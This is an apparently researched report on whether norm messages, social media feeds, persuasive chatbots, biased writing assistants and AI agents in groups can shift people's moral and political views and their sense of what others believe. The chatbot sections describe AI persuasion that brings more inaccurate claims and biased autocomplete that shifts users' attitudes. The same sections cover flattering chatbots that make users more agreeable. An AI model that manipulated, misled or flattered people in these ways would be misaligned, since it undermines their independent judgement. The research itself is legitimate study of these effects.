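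Ordinary norm messages have raised similar doubts. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) covers their use to improve health in developed countries. Some of the campaigns had succeeded, but the researchers advised policymakers to be cautious about expecting such messages to work, according to the University of Innsbruck.

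The messages may have failed for reasons other than the idea being wrong. In the workplace cafeterias, where banners, posters and floor stickers carried the message for eight weeks, more than half of the 155 customers researchers interviewed did not remember seeing the materials, and only three could correctly recall the message. In the study by Aldoh's group that preceded the 2024 one, over 80 per cent of participants already expected people to eat less meat in future, so a message about the trend would not have been new to them. Other people may not believe the message.

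The trials are also weak evidence about cascades. Other customers can barely see what someone orders for lunch, so even a successful message had little chance to spread beyond the people it persuaded. The trials measured the message's direct effect, which was usually tiny, and could not have measured how people respond when they see others change. A small effect can matter a great deal in a population close to its tipping point, but these trials give no reason to think that meat eating is near one.

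### How long the effects last

Few researchers have followed people for long. Paluck surveyed her listeners at the end of the year-long broadcasts and left open whether the new norms would last. Tankard and Paluck's panel ended four weeks after the marriage ruling, and Arias's evidence covers only days.

In the longest measurement for dynamic norms, a 2021 study by Sparkman and colleagues, Americans who read opinion articles about the growing number of people cutting back on meat reported eating 7 to 9 per cent less of it for at least five months. When the team repeated the study with a nationally representative sample, neither these articles nor a set urging people to give up meat entirely made a difference. Aldoh and colleagues note that the original effect appeared among people who, like the first sample, were younger, more liberal and more educated than the country as a whole.

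In *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?*, Mehic (2026) combined 140 results from 42 publications on other kinds of environmental nudge, meaning prompts that steer people's choices without forbidding anything. The effects weakened over time but were still statistically significant up to about 60 days after the intervention. After that, results varied more between studies.

Perceived norms can therefore change quickly, but the message may need repeating unless people's visible behaviour soon confirms it. After the Supreme Court's ruling, couples began to marry at once, which provided that confirmation, but a poster in a canteen has nothing comparable to support it.

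### Cheap to send and easy to fake

Trend messages are easy to repeat, which makes it tempting to try many versions on many audiences. A false message can also work. Tankard and Paluck raised people's estimates of public support for same-sex marriage by citing an invented panel of experts, and readers had no easy way to discover that the panel did not exist. Claims about growth are particularly hard to check because a reader would need to know what people did before as well as what they do now.

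A true message can also mislead. A campaigner could accurately cite a 2019 Gallup survey in which 23 per cent of Americans said they had eaten less meat over the past year and 5 per cent said they had eaten more. Yet meat consumption has been rising almost everywhere for decades, according to Regression to the Meat. Both can be true if people overstate how much they have cut back or if a few people eat much more. A diner who reads only the survey result will get the wrong idea of where the norm is heading.

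The weak results for meat suggest some limit on what a dishonest sender could achieve. Eating habits are hard to break, and few people hide a wish to be vegetarian for fear of their neighbours. A false trend message would probably have more effect on a norm that many people privately dislike and follow only because they think others support it. It would probably also have more effect if people knew that others were receiving it, as the Mexican villagers within reach of the loudspeaker could assume. Experimenters have begun to test whether people respond in the same way when an AI system supplies the message.

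## How social media feeds amplify moral outrage

A social media feed gives its users a new impression of what other people think every time they open it. Ranking algorithms choose which posts they see, mostly by predicting what each user will click on, like, share or reply to and putting those posts first. Billions of people use these platforms, so feeds offer the earliest large-scale evidence of how machines can affect moral opinion.

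Most of that evidence concerns moral outrage. People express moral outrage when they respond to a perceived breach of their morals with anger, disgust or contempt, and blame someone or want them punished. Outrage is one of the sanctions that enforce norms, and it can also help campaigners overturn them.

### Learning from likes

For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) collected 12.7 million tweets from the histories of 7,331 Twitter users. Half of the users had tweeted about the 2018 fight over Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about a passenger United Airlines had forcibly removed from an overbooked plane. The researchers trained software on 26,000 labelled tweets until it recognised outrage about as reliably as expert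 readers. They then tested whether people expressed more outrage the day after their outraged tweets had received more likes and shares.

Brady and his co-authors found that when the likes and shares for someone's outraged tweets doubled, that person expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day. For someone who posts one outraged tweet a day, a lasting doubling would add about one more every five to seven weeks, unless the effect builds on itself. The pattern was weaker for negative tweets in general, and it disappeared among the less political users. People whose contacts were ideologically extreme expressed more outrage whatever their own politics, and likes made less difference to them. The researchers suggest that these users had already learned from their feeds what was normal.

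Tweet histories can't show whether outraged networks make people express more outrage, since angry people may seek out angry networks. The researchers therefore ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a "new" network. For some, three quarters of the tweets expressed outrage, and for the rest none did. Participants then chose 30 times between an outraged and a neutral tweet to post, trying to collect as many likes as they could. On the first choice, before anyone had received a like, people who had seen the outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet by about five to one, while those who had seen the calm feed favoured the neutral one by less than two to one.

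In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and both groups came to choose them more often. In the second, the calm network gave more likes to neutral tweets, and its members learned to post those instead. Likes can evidently lead people to post either kind of tweet, so which kind spreads depends largely on what users and the platform's ranking system reward.

The experiments tested how people learn to please an audience. Participants chose between tweets that other people had written. Brady and colleagues say they measured the expression of outrage, not the feeling.

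Kanik and Hakobyan (2024), in *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media*, show how far people's posts can differ from their opinions. In their model people's opinions never change, but people enjoy getting likes and only like posts that match their own view. Suppose someone with no strong view on abortion has 100 followers: 45 are for it, 45 are against it and 10 are neutral. A neutral post can get 10 likes and a partisan one 45, so a person who cares enough about likes will take a side. If all neutral people do this, their view disappears from the platform, and they end up worse off because they see only posts they disagree with. They falsify their preferences to get likes, whereas people in Kuran's model mostly did so because they feared punishment.

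### Reading more anger than there is

Readers also tend to overestimate the outrage behind political tweets. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) used software to find new tweets about American politics, then messaged the writers within 15 minutes to ask how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing. Other people then read the tweets and judged the writers' outrage and happiness. The study included 333 writers and 650 observers, according to Dolan (2023) in *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets*. Observers judged happiness fairly accurately but saw more outrage than the writers reported. People who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated outrage more.

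Some users may have written more angrily than they felt, in which case observers read their words correctly. Brady told Dolan that the early data suggest such exaggeration can't explain the whole gap between the anger users felt and the anger observers perceived, though the study was not designed to separate exaggeration from misreading. Either way, readers overestimate others' anger, so the distinction hardly matters for the perceived norm.

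The researchers then built artificial feeds. People whose feed was full of the kind of tweets whose outrage readers tend to overestimate thought the network was more outraged, more extreme and more hostile to the other party. They also rated new outraged tweets as more socially appropriate, according to Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023). Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated some of the data in the first three studies, but the reported effects remained when he corrected it.

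This is the closest link between feeds and the models of sudden change, because a few posts changed what people thought others felt and would accept. Goldenberg and Willer, in *Amplification of emotion on social media*, point out that the exaggeration can happen when people write, again when readers interpret a post, and again when readers generalise from several posts to a whole group.

### What the ranking adds

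*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological one to find out what the algorithm contributes. In February 2023, the researchers collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Each user then rated all the tweets, with the two sets mixed in random order.

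| Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones, in standard deviations | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

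Overall, users slightly preferred the posts the algorithm chose to those in a chronological feed, but for political posts they preferred the chronological feed. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so some of the posts that held their attention were ones they said they didn't want.

Ranking tweets by what people say they want to see would not have fully solved the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets this way, the selection became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might do better.

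*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 Americans with the values they said they held, such as caring, tradition and security. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30. The posts that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts tended slightly against their values, with a correlation of −0.15, and the mismatch was larger for Democrats. The algorithm promoted posts about tradition and obeying rules and demoted those about caring for others.

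One possible reason is that people reply to posts that annoy them. Replies matched users' values less well than likes and reposts did, and X may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An angry reply would then bring the user more posts like the one that provoked it. Epstein and colleagues analysed only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and say that researchers still need to test this explanation directly.

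On TikTok, users have less control over what they see. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments and found that Republican and Democratic accounts received systematically different amounts of partisan content. Differences in human taste can't explain the result, because the researchers controlled the accounts.

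### The loop in numbers

Suppose the 1,000 users of a platform start arguing over whether restaurants that serve octopus deserve public condemnation. In a week, 100 heavy users write 18 posts each and the other 900 write one each. Eighty per cent of the heavy users and 20 per cent of the others condemn the restaurants, which comes to 26 per cent of all users.

The heavy users write 1,800 of the 2,700 posts, and everyone posts what they think. Condemnation therefore appears in 1,440 of the heavy users' posts and 180 of the others', which is 60 per cent of the total. A view held by about a quarter of users already looks like the majority view before any algorithm is involved.

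Posts that condemn the restaurants also draw more likes and replies. If the ranking therefore shows each of them twice as often as a calm post, they make up 75 per cent of what people see. A reader who treats the feed as a sample of the public will conclude that three quarters of people condemn the restaurants, when only about a quarter do.

That mistake then affects what people write. Suppose half of the ordinary users who see nothing wrong with octopus decide not to post about it. That removes 360 calm posts, and condemning posts rise to 82 per cent of what people see, though nobody has changed their mind about octopus. If some people with low thresholds then condemn the restaurants because everyone else seems to, and get likes for it, the share rises again. AI-controlled accounts could enlarge the loud tenth, but this feedback doesn't depend on them.

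The evidence is stronger for some parts of this loop than for others. Audits of real platforms support the claim that feeds show a skewed sample, and Brady of Northwestern says that a small minority of very political users push much of the most extreme content. Rewards seem to make people express more outrage, though the measured effect is small. Researchers have shown mainly with artificial feeds that people misjudge the norm. The two experiments in which people copied the feed they had just seen support the idea that a mistaken norm leads to more outrage, but nobody has tracked this through several rounds on a real platform.

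### Changing the feed

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta ran separate experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which they put posts in chronological order, removed reshared posts, reduced content from like-minded sources or took out political adverts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes detectably affected polarisation or other political attitudes. This suggests that feeds don't strongly influence people's attitudes.

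Researchers who targeted hostile posts directly have found small effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2024, without the company's help. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to check their feeds for antidemocratic attitudes and hostility to the other party. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving such posts down for some people and adding more of them for others.

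People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than people whose feeds stayed the same, while those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the national trend, but the margins of error are wide enough that either effect could be close to zero. Anger changed by about 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but the difference was no longer detectable in the survey afterwards.

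Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. They compared the normal feeds with five alternatives, including ones that promoted compassionate posts, added reliable news or favoured posts that both parties would value. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations, which is tiny. The effect seems larger when measured as the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. That gap shrank by 1.5 degrees, and it has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year.

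The same experiment, run on real platforms, did not detectably change people's support for partisan violence or how much support for it they thought there was. The second is a perceived norm, and artificial feeds had easily changed similar perceptions. People come to a real feed with years of impressions already formed, and most also have a phone, where the extension could not change what they saw.

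Similarly, when Gauthier and colleagues switched people between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds, they found mixed effects on political opinions and no change in feelings about the other party. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025) reports that an attempt to change who takes part in political discussions on Reddit made no significant difference to political attitudes.

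Outrage may not lead people to act. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes a study of 1.2 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions. Outraged posts spread further but did not always bring more signatures, even though signing takes only a minute.

So far, feeds are a better precedent for machines changing what people say and what they think others feel than for machines changing moral beliefs. The experiments leave a gap that matters for cascades, because they changed the feeds of scattered individuals while everyone else went on posting as before. Stray's team expects a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everybody, because writers would then have different incentives and people would influence one another. Milli and colleagues similarly note that the chronological feed is full of posts by people who have spent years learning what the algorithm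 promotes. A platform could test this by changing the ranking for randomly chosen whole communities, then comparing what their members post, what they think their neighbours believe and what they believe themselves.

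## How far chatbots change private opinions

Changing people's social media feeds has mostly not changed their political attitudes. A ten-minute conversation with a chatbot changes them much more at first. Researchers have measured this mainly by paying people to talk to an AI system instructed to persuade them. Most of the change fades within months, and few people would seek out such conversations, so the effect on a whole population may be small.

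### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments led by Kobi Hackenburg at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without knowing which, and then rated it again. A persuader's effect is the difference between the final ratings of participants who talked to that persuader and those of a control group, who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

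AI moved people by about 13 points. Every group of human persuaders did worse, although the best could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 7 days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
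| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average, and people who had talked to AI gave 21.3p more.

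These were text conversations between strangers, and the humans could not paste in prepared answers. A friend or a canvasser at the door might be more persuasive.

### More claims, and less accurate ones

AI was more persuasive largely because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

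An earlier, larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. In it, 19 language models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Models told simply to be persuasive shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and those told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than half a point. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those told simply to be persuasive, which is a reason not to assume that AI's persuasiveness comes from moral language.

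Small models can be persuasive too. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial one. Safeguards at the biggest companies would not stop someone from doing the same.

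Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. On average, 16 per cent of the models' claims were inaccurate. The figure was about 30 per cent for a system with every setting chosen to persuade, which would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims, because instructing a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

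In the debater experiments, how often a partner made inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the partner had lied. Some participants may have changed their minds for reasons they would reject after checking the facts, so a change of mind brought about by argument isn't always well considered. But campaigners also mislead people, and an accurate chatbot could leave its users better informed than they would otherwise be.

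### Candidates and policies

Party loyalty reduces chatbots' effect on opinions. Before the 2024 election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that remained a month later. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the average effect of a political advert (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). But the shift reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Kalla and Broockman also found that party loyalty reduces persuasion in traditional campaigns.

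Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, so hidden intent can't explain the effect.

Some estimates are lower. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that AI messages shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and that neither tailoring nor dialogue clearly improved on a single generic message. But in Hackenburg's much larger samples, dialogue was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message.

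Joshua Kalla, whose work on campaigns supports the sceptics' case, has also tested chatbots. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot raised the share of Americans who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 points. Five weeks later, about 5 points of that gain remained. A three-minute video of a teacher explaining his support worked as well. In a second experiment, which included the issue of transgender people's use of public toilets, the chatbot did no better than ordinary campaign adverts. The chatbots used models from 2024 and early 2025, and Hackenburg's later experiments used stronger ones.

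Results from one country may not hold in another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested a Google model on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The model's influence differed significantly between countries and between public policy, finance and health.

### Moral judgements

Few experiments deal with moral questions directly, and they are much smaller. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, prompted one chatbot to reason from moral rules and another to reason from outcomes. They asked 124 people to judge 20 harmful acts, first alone and a week later after discussing each case with one of the chatbots. In half the cases the harm achieves a greater good, and in the other half it doesn't. If a person rejects a share G of the acts that do achieve a greater good and a share N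 of those that don't, the standard measures are

U = N − G and D = G / (1 − U),

where U is the person's leaning towards outcomes and D their leaning towards rules. Someone who rejects 60 per cent of the useful harms and 90 per cent of the useless ones has a U of 0.3 and a D of about 0.86.

Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and by 0.98 in their leaning towards outcomes. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. But the follow-up used the same 20 cases, so some people may have remembered a conclusion without adopting the principle behind it.

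In a second study, with 274 Americans, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot leaned more towards rule-based thinking than a control group did. This leaning was associated with less willingness to vote for any of 11 new policies, including legal euthanasia, mandatory vaccination and the death penalty, although the chatbot had discussed none of them. The outcome-based chatbot had no comparable effect. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules worry more about approving a change that might be wrong than about leaving things alone. If so, a popular assistant that reasoned this way could slow moral change on any issue.

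In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. On a 9-point scale, a chatbot arguing for leniency lowered an average rating of 7.5 to 7.0, and one arguing for strictness raised an average of 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes were still there two weeks later. But the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle anyway when people answer again. Teng and colleagues say further analysis rules out this explanation. The control cases can't settle the question because their average rating was already near the middle.

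On a 0–100 scale, those changes would be about 6 and 16 points, similar in size to the effects on policy. No experiment of this kind seems to have compared moral, factual and policy questions. Participants probably had no public position to defend on the scenarios, and a view that is part of someone's religion or politics may be harder to shift.

### Writing assistants

An AI system can also change people's opinions without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

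Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested the effect of biased AI writing suggestions on 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote. Opinions moved about half a point towards the AI's side on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept its suggestions, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. The suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments, and warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

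*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People writing with an assistant spend less time recalling their own ideas and more time judging and developing the ones it suggests. They may then take the result for their own opinion.

One limit on chatbots' influence is that people have to choose to discuss a moral question with them, but writing assistants don't have this limit. Someone using one to draft an email to a school about its uniform policy may get an opinion on the policy as well as help with grammar.

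### How much lasts and how many people it reaches

In September 2026 Hackenburg's team contacted the people from the debater experiments again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the earlier study, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect had remained after one month.

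A small effect lasted through ten months in which these participants were also exposed to news and their friends' views. But the conversations included no rival persuader. If two opposing campaigns used equally persuasive chatbots on the same people, their effects might largely cancel out.

The effect on a whole population depends on three numbers. Let x be the average change immediately after a conversation, d the share of it that lasts and r the share of the population that has such a conversation. If nobody else changes their mind, average opinion moves by

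x · d · r.

Raising r is hard. Chen and colleagues ran adverts on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw them, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. The same campaign, scaled up to 130 million American adults, would win about 57,000 votes.

At the other extreme, more than half the population of some countries uses AI, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This share is an upper limit for r, since most of those people are not asking for moral argument.

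| Assumption | x (points) | Still there later, x·d | r | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts invite people to chat | 13 | 5 after five weeks | 0.9% | 0.04 |
| One person in ten talks to an AI like the debaters' opponent | 12.9 | 1.9 after ten months | 10% | 0.19 |
| Half of all people do | 12.9 | 1.9 after ten months | 50% | 0.95 |
| Half of all people talk to the most persuasive design | 15.9 | 6.7 after one month | 50% | 3.3 |

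The bottom row assumes that 42 per cent of the effect lasts, the highest figure measured for GPT-4o. All the rows assume that the AI argues for the same side with everyone, and that people respond as paid participants did. Participants in the debater experiments spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation, which is a long time for unpaid people to spend on a political argument.

The effects of repeated conversations could add up. If 40 per cent of the effect survived each month and every monthly conversation worked as well as the first, the effect left at the end of each month would approach 67 per cent of one conversation's initial effect, compared with 40 per cent a month after a single conversation. No one has yet tested whether this happens.

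### When a small shift is enough

A shift of less than one point would be harmless in most populations, but Granovetter's bell-curve crowd, with its average threshold of 25 per cent, shows when it would not be. Suppose the standard deviation of the thresholds is 12, just below the 12.2 at which the crowd tips without any outside push. About 4 per cent take part and everyone else waits. Solving r = F(r) for lower average thresholds, where r is now the share taking part, shows that this resting point disappears if everyone's threshold falls by about a third of a point. Participation then climbs until everyone has joined.

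If the standard deviation is 8, people are more alike and hardly anyone takes part. Thresholds would have to fall by about 7 points before the crowd tipped.

If we assume that each point of persuasion lowers a person's threshold by one point, the 0.95-point shift in the table would tip the varied crowd but barely affect the uniform one. Even the 3.3-point shift would move the uniform crowd less than halfway to tipping. The adverts would tip neither crowd. Nobody could be sure beforehand which kind of crowd a real population was.

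The national average can also hide local effects. A campaign that reached one person in a hundred nationally might reach most of a single congregation or online group, and that group could tip while the rest of the country did not change.

### Moving people who already agree

A cascade also needs people to act, and chatbots may prompt action more effectively than their effects on opinion suggest. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI asked them to sign real petitions on subjects such as animal welfare and nuclear disarmament. Signing meant giving a name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

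The AI changed opinions most when it gave people facts about the issue, but this was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. A prompt that combined all the strategies had an effect of 23.7 points on signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

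Those existing supporters resemble Kuran's hidden dissenters. But signing a petition takes little effort, and neighbours probably wouldn't have minded these ones. We can't tell from the experiments whether a chatbot could get people to defy a norm that their families enforce. If it could, the fading of its influence would matter less than it does for opinion. In the charity experiment, AI's effect on giving had gone when researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later. But a signature stays on the petition after the signer's enthusiasm has passed, and other people can still count it.

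## Whether AI can change what people think others believe

When a chatbot changes someone's mind in private, friends and neighbours see the same behaviour as before, so their idea of what others believe stays the same. In Granovetter's and Kuran's models, people respond to what others appear to do. A private conversation can lower someone's threshold, but it can set off a cascade only if that person then does something others can see.

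A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a chatbot persuades 1,000 people. Let p be the chance that a persuaded person shows the new view in public, and k the average number of further people who show it because one person did. If k is below 1, the number of people showing the view settles at

1,000p / (1 − k).

With p at 0.05 and k at 0.5, that is 100 people. If p is zero, the number is zero, however well the chatbot argued. If k is above 1, each round of newcomers is larger than the last, and the view can spread until no one else is willing to join.

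More persuasive conversations don't necessarily raise p. In one of the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving people facts was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get signatures.

AI could still influence the perceived norm in four ways. People may talk differently after chatting with an AI, AI agents may post in public or join groups, assistants may tell users what most people think, and people may know that everyone else consults the same assistant.

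### Speaking aloud and answering in private

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared pressure from people with pressure from AI. They gave 165 people in Russia trolley-style moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some participants joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answers, usually contrary to common moral judgement. Others heard what they believed was an AI system, but a human assistant was playing recorded messages in a synthetic voice. The "AI" gave either an answer alone or an answer with a sentence or two of reasons. Participants in both the human and AI groups answered aloud, then filled in a form alone.

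An AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six actors did, and more than an AI that gave none. But 56 per cent of the spoken answers in the group with actors differed from what the same people wrote on their forms, compared with 2.6 per cent with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 per cent with the other AI. The paper describes its conformity score inconsistently, so the size of the influence is uncertain, but the groups differed greatly in how often people's spoken and written answers didn't match.

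Most people facing the actors were therefore falsifying their preferences, while hardly anyone facing the AI was. "What is AI going to do to me?" one participant asked. "A crowd might judge me." This suggests that an AI system people recognise as AI can change their private views but is unlikely to make them hide those views. AI accounts that pass for people might do both.

### What people pass on after a chat

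The best evidence that chatbots change how people talk concerns vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, examined 737,083 hours of podcasts, keeping only unscripted conversation. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve". The researchers estimated how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT by combining usage data for other words that had followed the same trend before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in science and technology podcasts 44 per cent more often than estimated.

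They also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, people described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent.

"Delve" later fell to 15 per cent below its expected level in the same podcasts, around the time a new model arrived and people began to recognise the word as a sign of AI. "Boast" and "meticulous" remained elevated. Speakers may drop an AI habit once listeners can spot it, but keep less conspicuous ones. However, a speaker's use of "meticulous" doesn't reveal their view on euthanasia, and Yakura and colleagues did not test whether moral views spread in the same way.

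Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to opinion in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*. They had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps the environment, first with a chatbot and then by text with a person. The chatbot always opposed the participant's view, always supported it, or gave both sides. After talking to the opposing chatbot, 59 per cent changed their stance, compared with 31 per cent after the balanced one and 33 per cent after the supportive one. Moving to "not sure" counted as a change.

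The supportive chatbot affected the next conversation more. People who had talked to it expressed agreement with their human partner in 49 per cent of exchanges, compared with 31 per cent among those who had talked to the opposing chatbot, even though the partner had been told to disagree with them at first. A flattering assistant may therefore make its users more likely to agree with whoever they talk to next, which would strengthen whichever view is already common around them. The analysis treated each exchange as independent, although each person contributed about six, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The partner was also a research assistant following a script, so the experiment could not show whether a real partner would have changed their mind about what other people think.

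In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without help from a leading AI model, and 11,091 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing which ones had AI help. As the title indicates, the help distorted how readers saw the writers and their opinions. But each reader was judging the writer of a paragraph, not estimating what the public thinks.

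Only simulations, such as those by Tsirtsis and colleagues, have taken that further step.

### AI agents inside a group

When an AI agent takes part in a group, the other members see what it writes, so it doesn't need to persuade anyone in private first. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how many agents it takes to change what a group agrees on. Each group had 24 members. In each of 40 rounds, the computer paired members at random and showed everyone the same abstract shape made of simple geometric pieces. Both partners described it in one sentence, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned more money. The human players, students at Chinese universities, knew that a partner might be an AI but not how many AIs there were.

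The researchers measured agreement as the average similarity of members' sentences in the last round:

| AI agents among the 24 members | Final agreement | Compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.75 | +8% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.53 | −23% |
| 12 (50%) | 0.59 | −15% |
| 18 (75%) | 0.73 | +4% |

In groups with three agents, the agents seem to have adapted to the people and helped them agree. With eight or twelve agents, neither side adapted fully to the other. With eighteen, the group agreed again, but on the agents' way of describing the shape. Descriptions used words such as "rabbit" and "sit" where people led, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" where agents led.

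Chen and colleagues report that eight agents, a third of the group, contributed 61 per cent of the final words, adjusted for the number of agents and people. On this measure, 50 per cent would mean that agents and people contributed equally per head. A score of 61 per cent corresponds to agents using each lasting word, soon after it first appeared, about one and a half times as often per head as people did.

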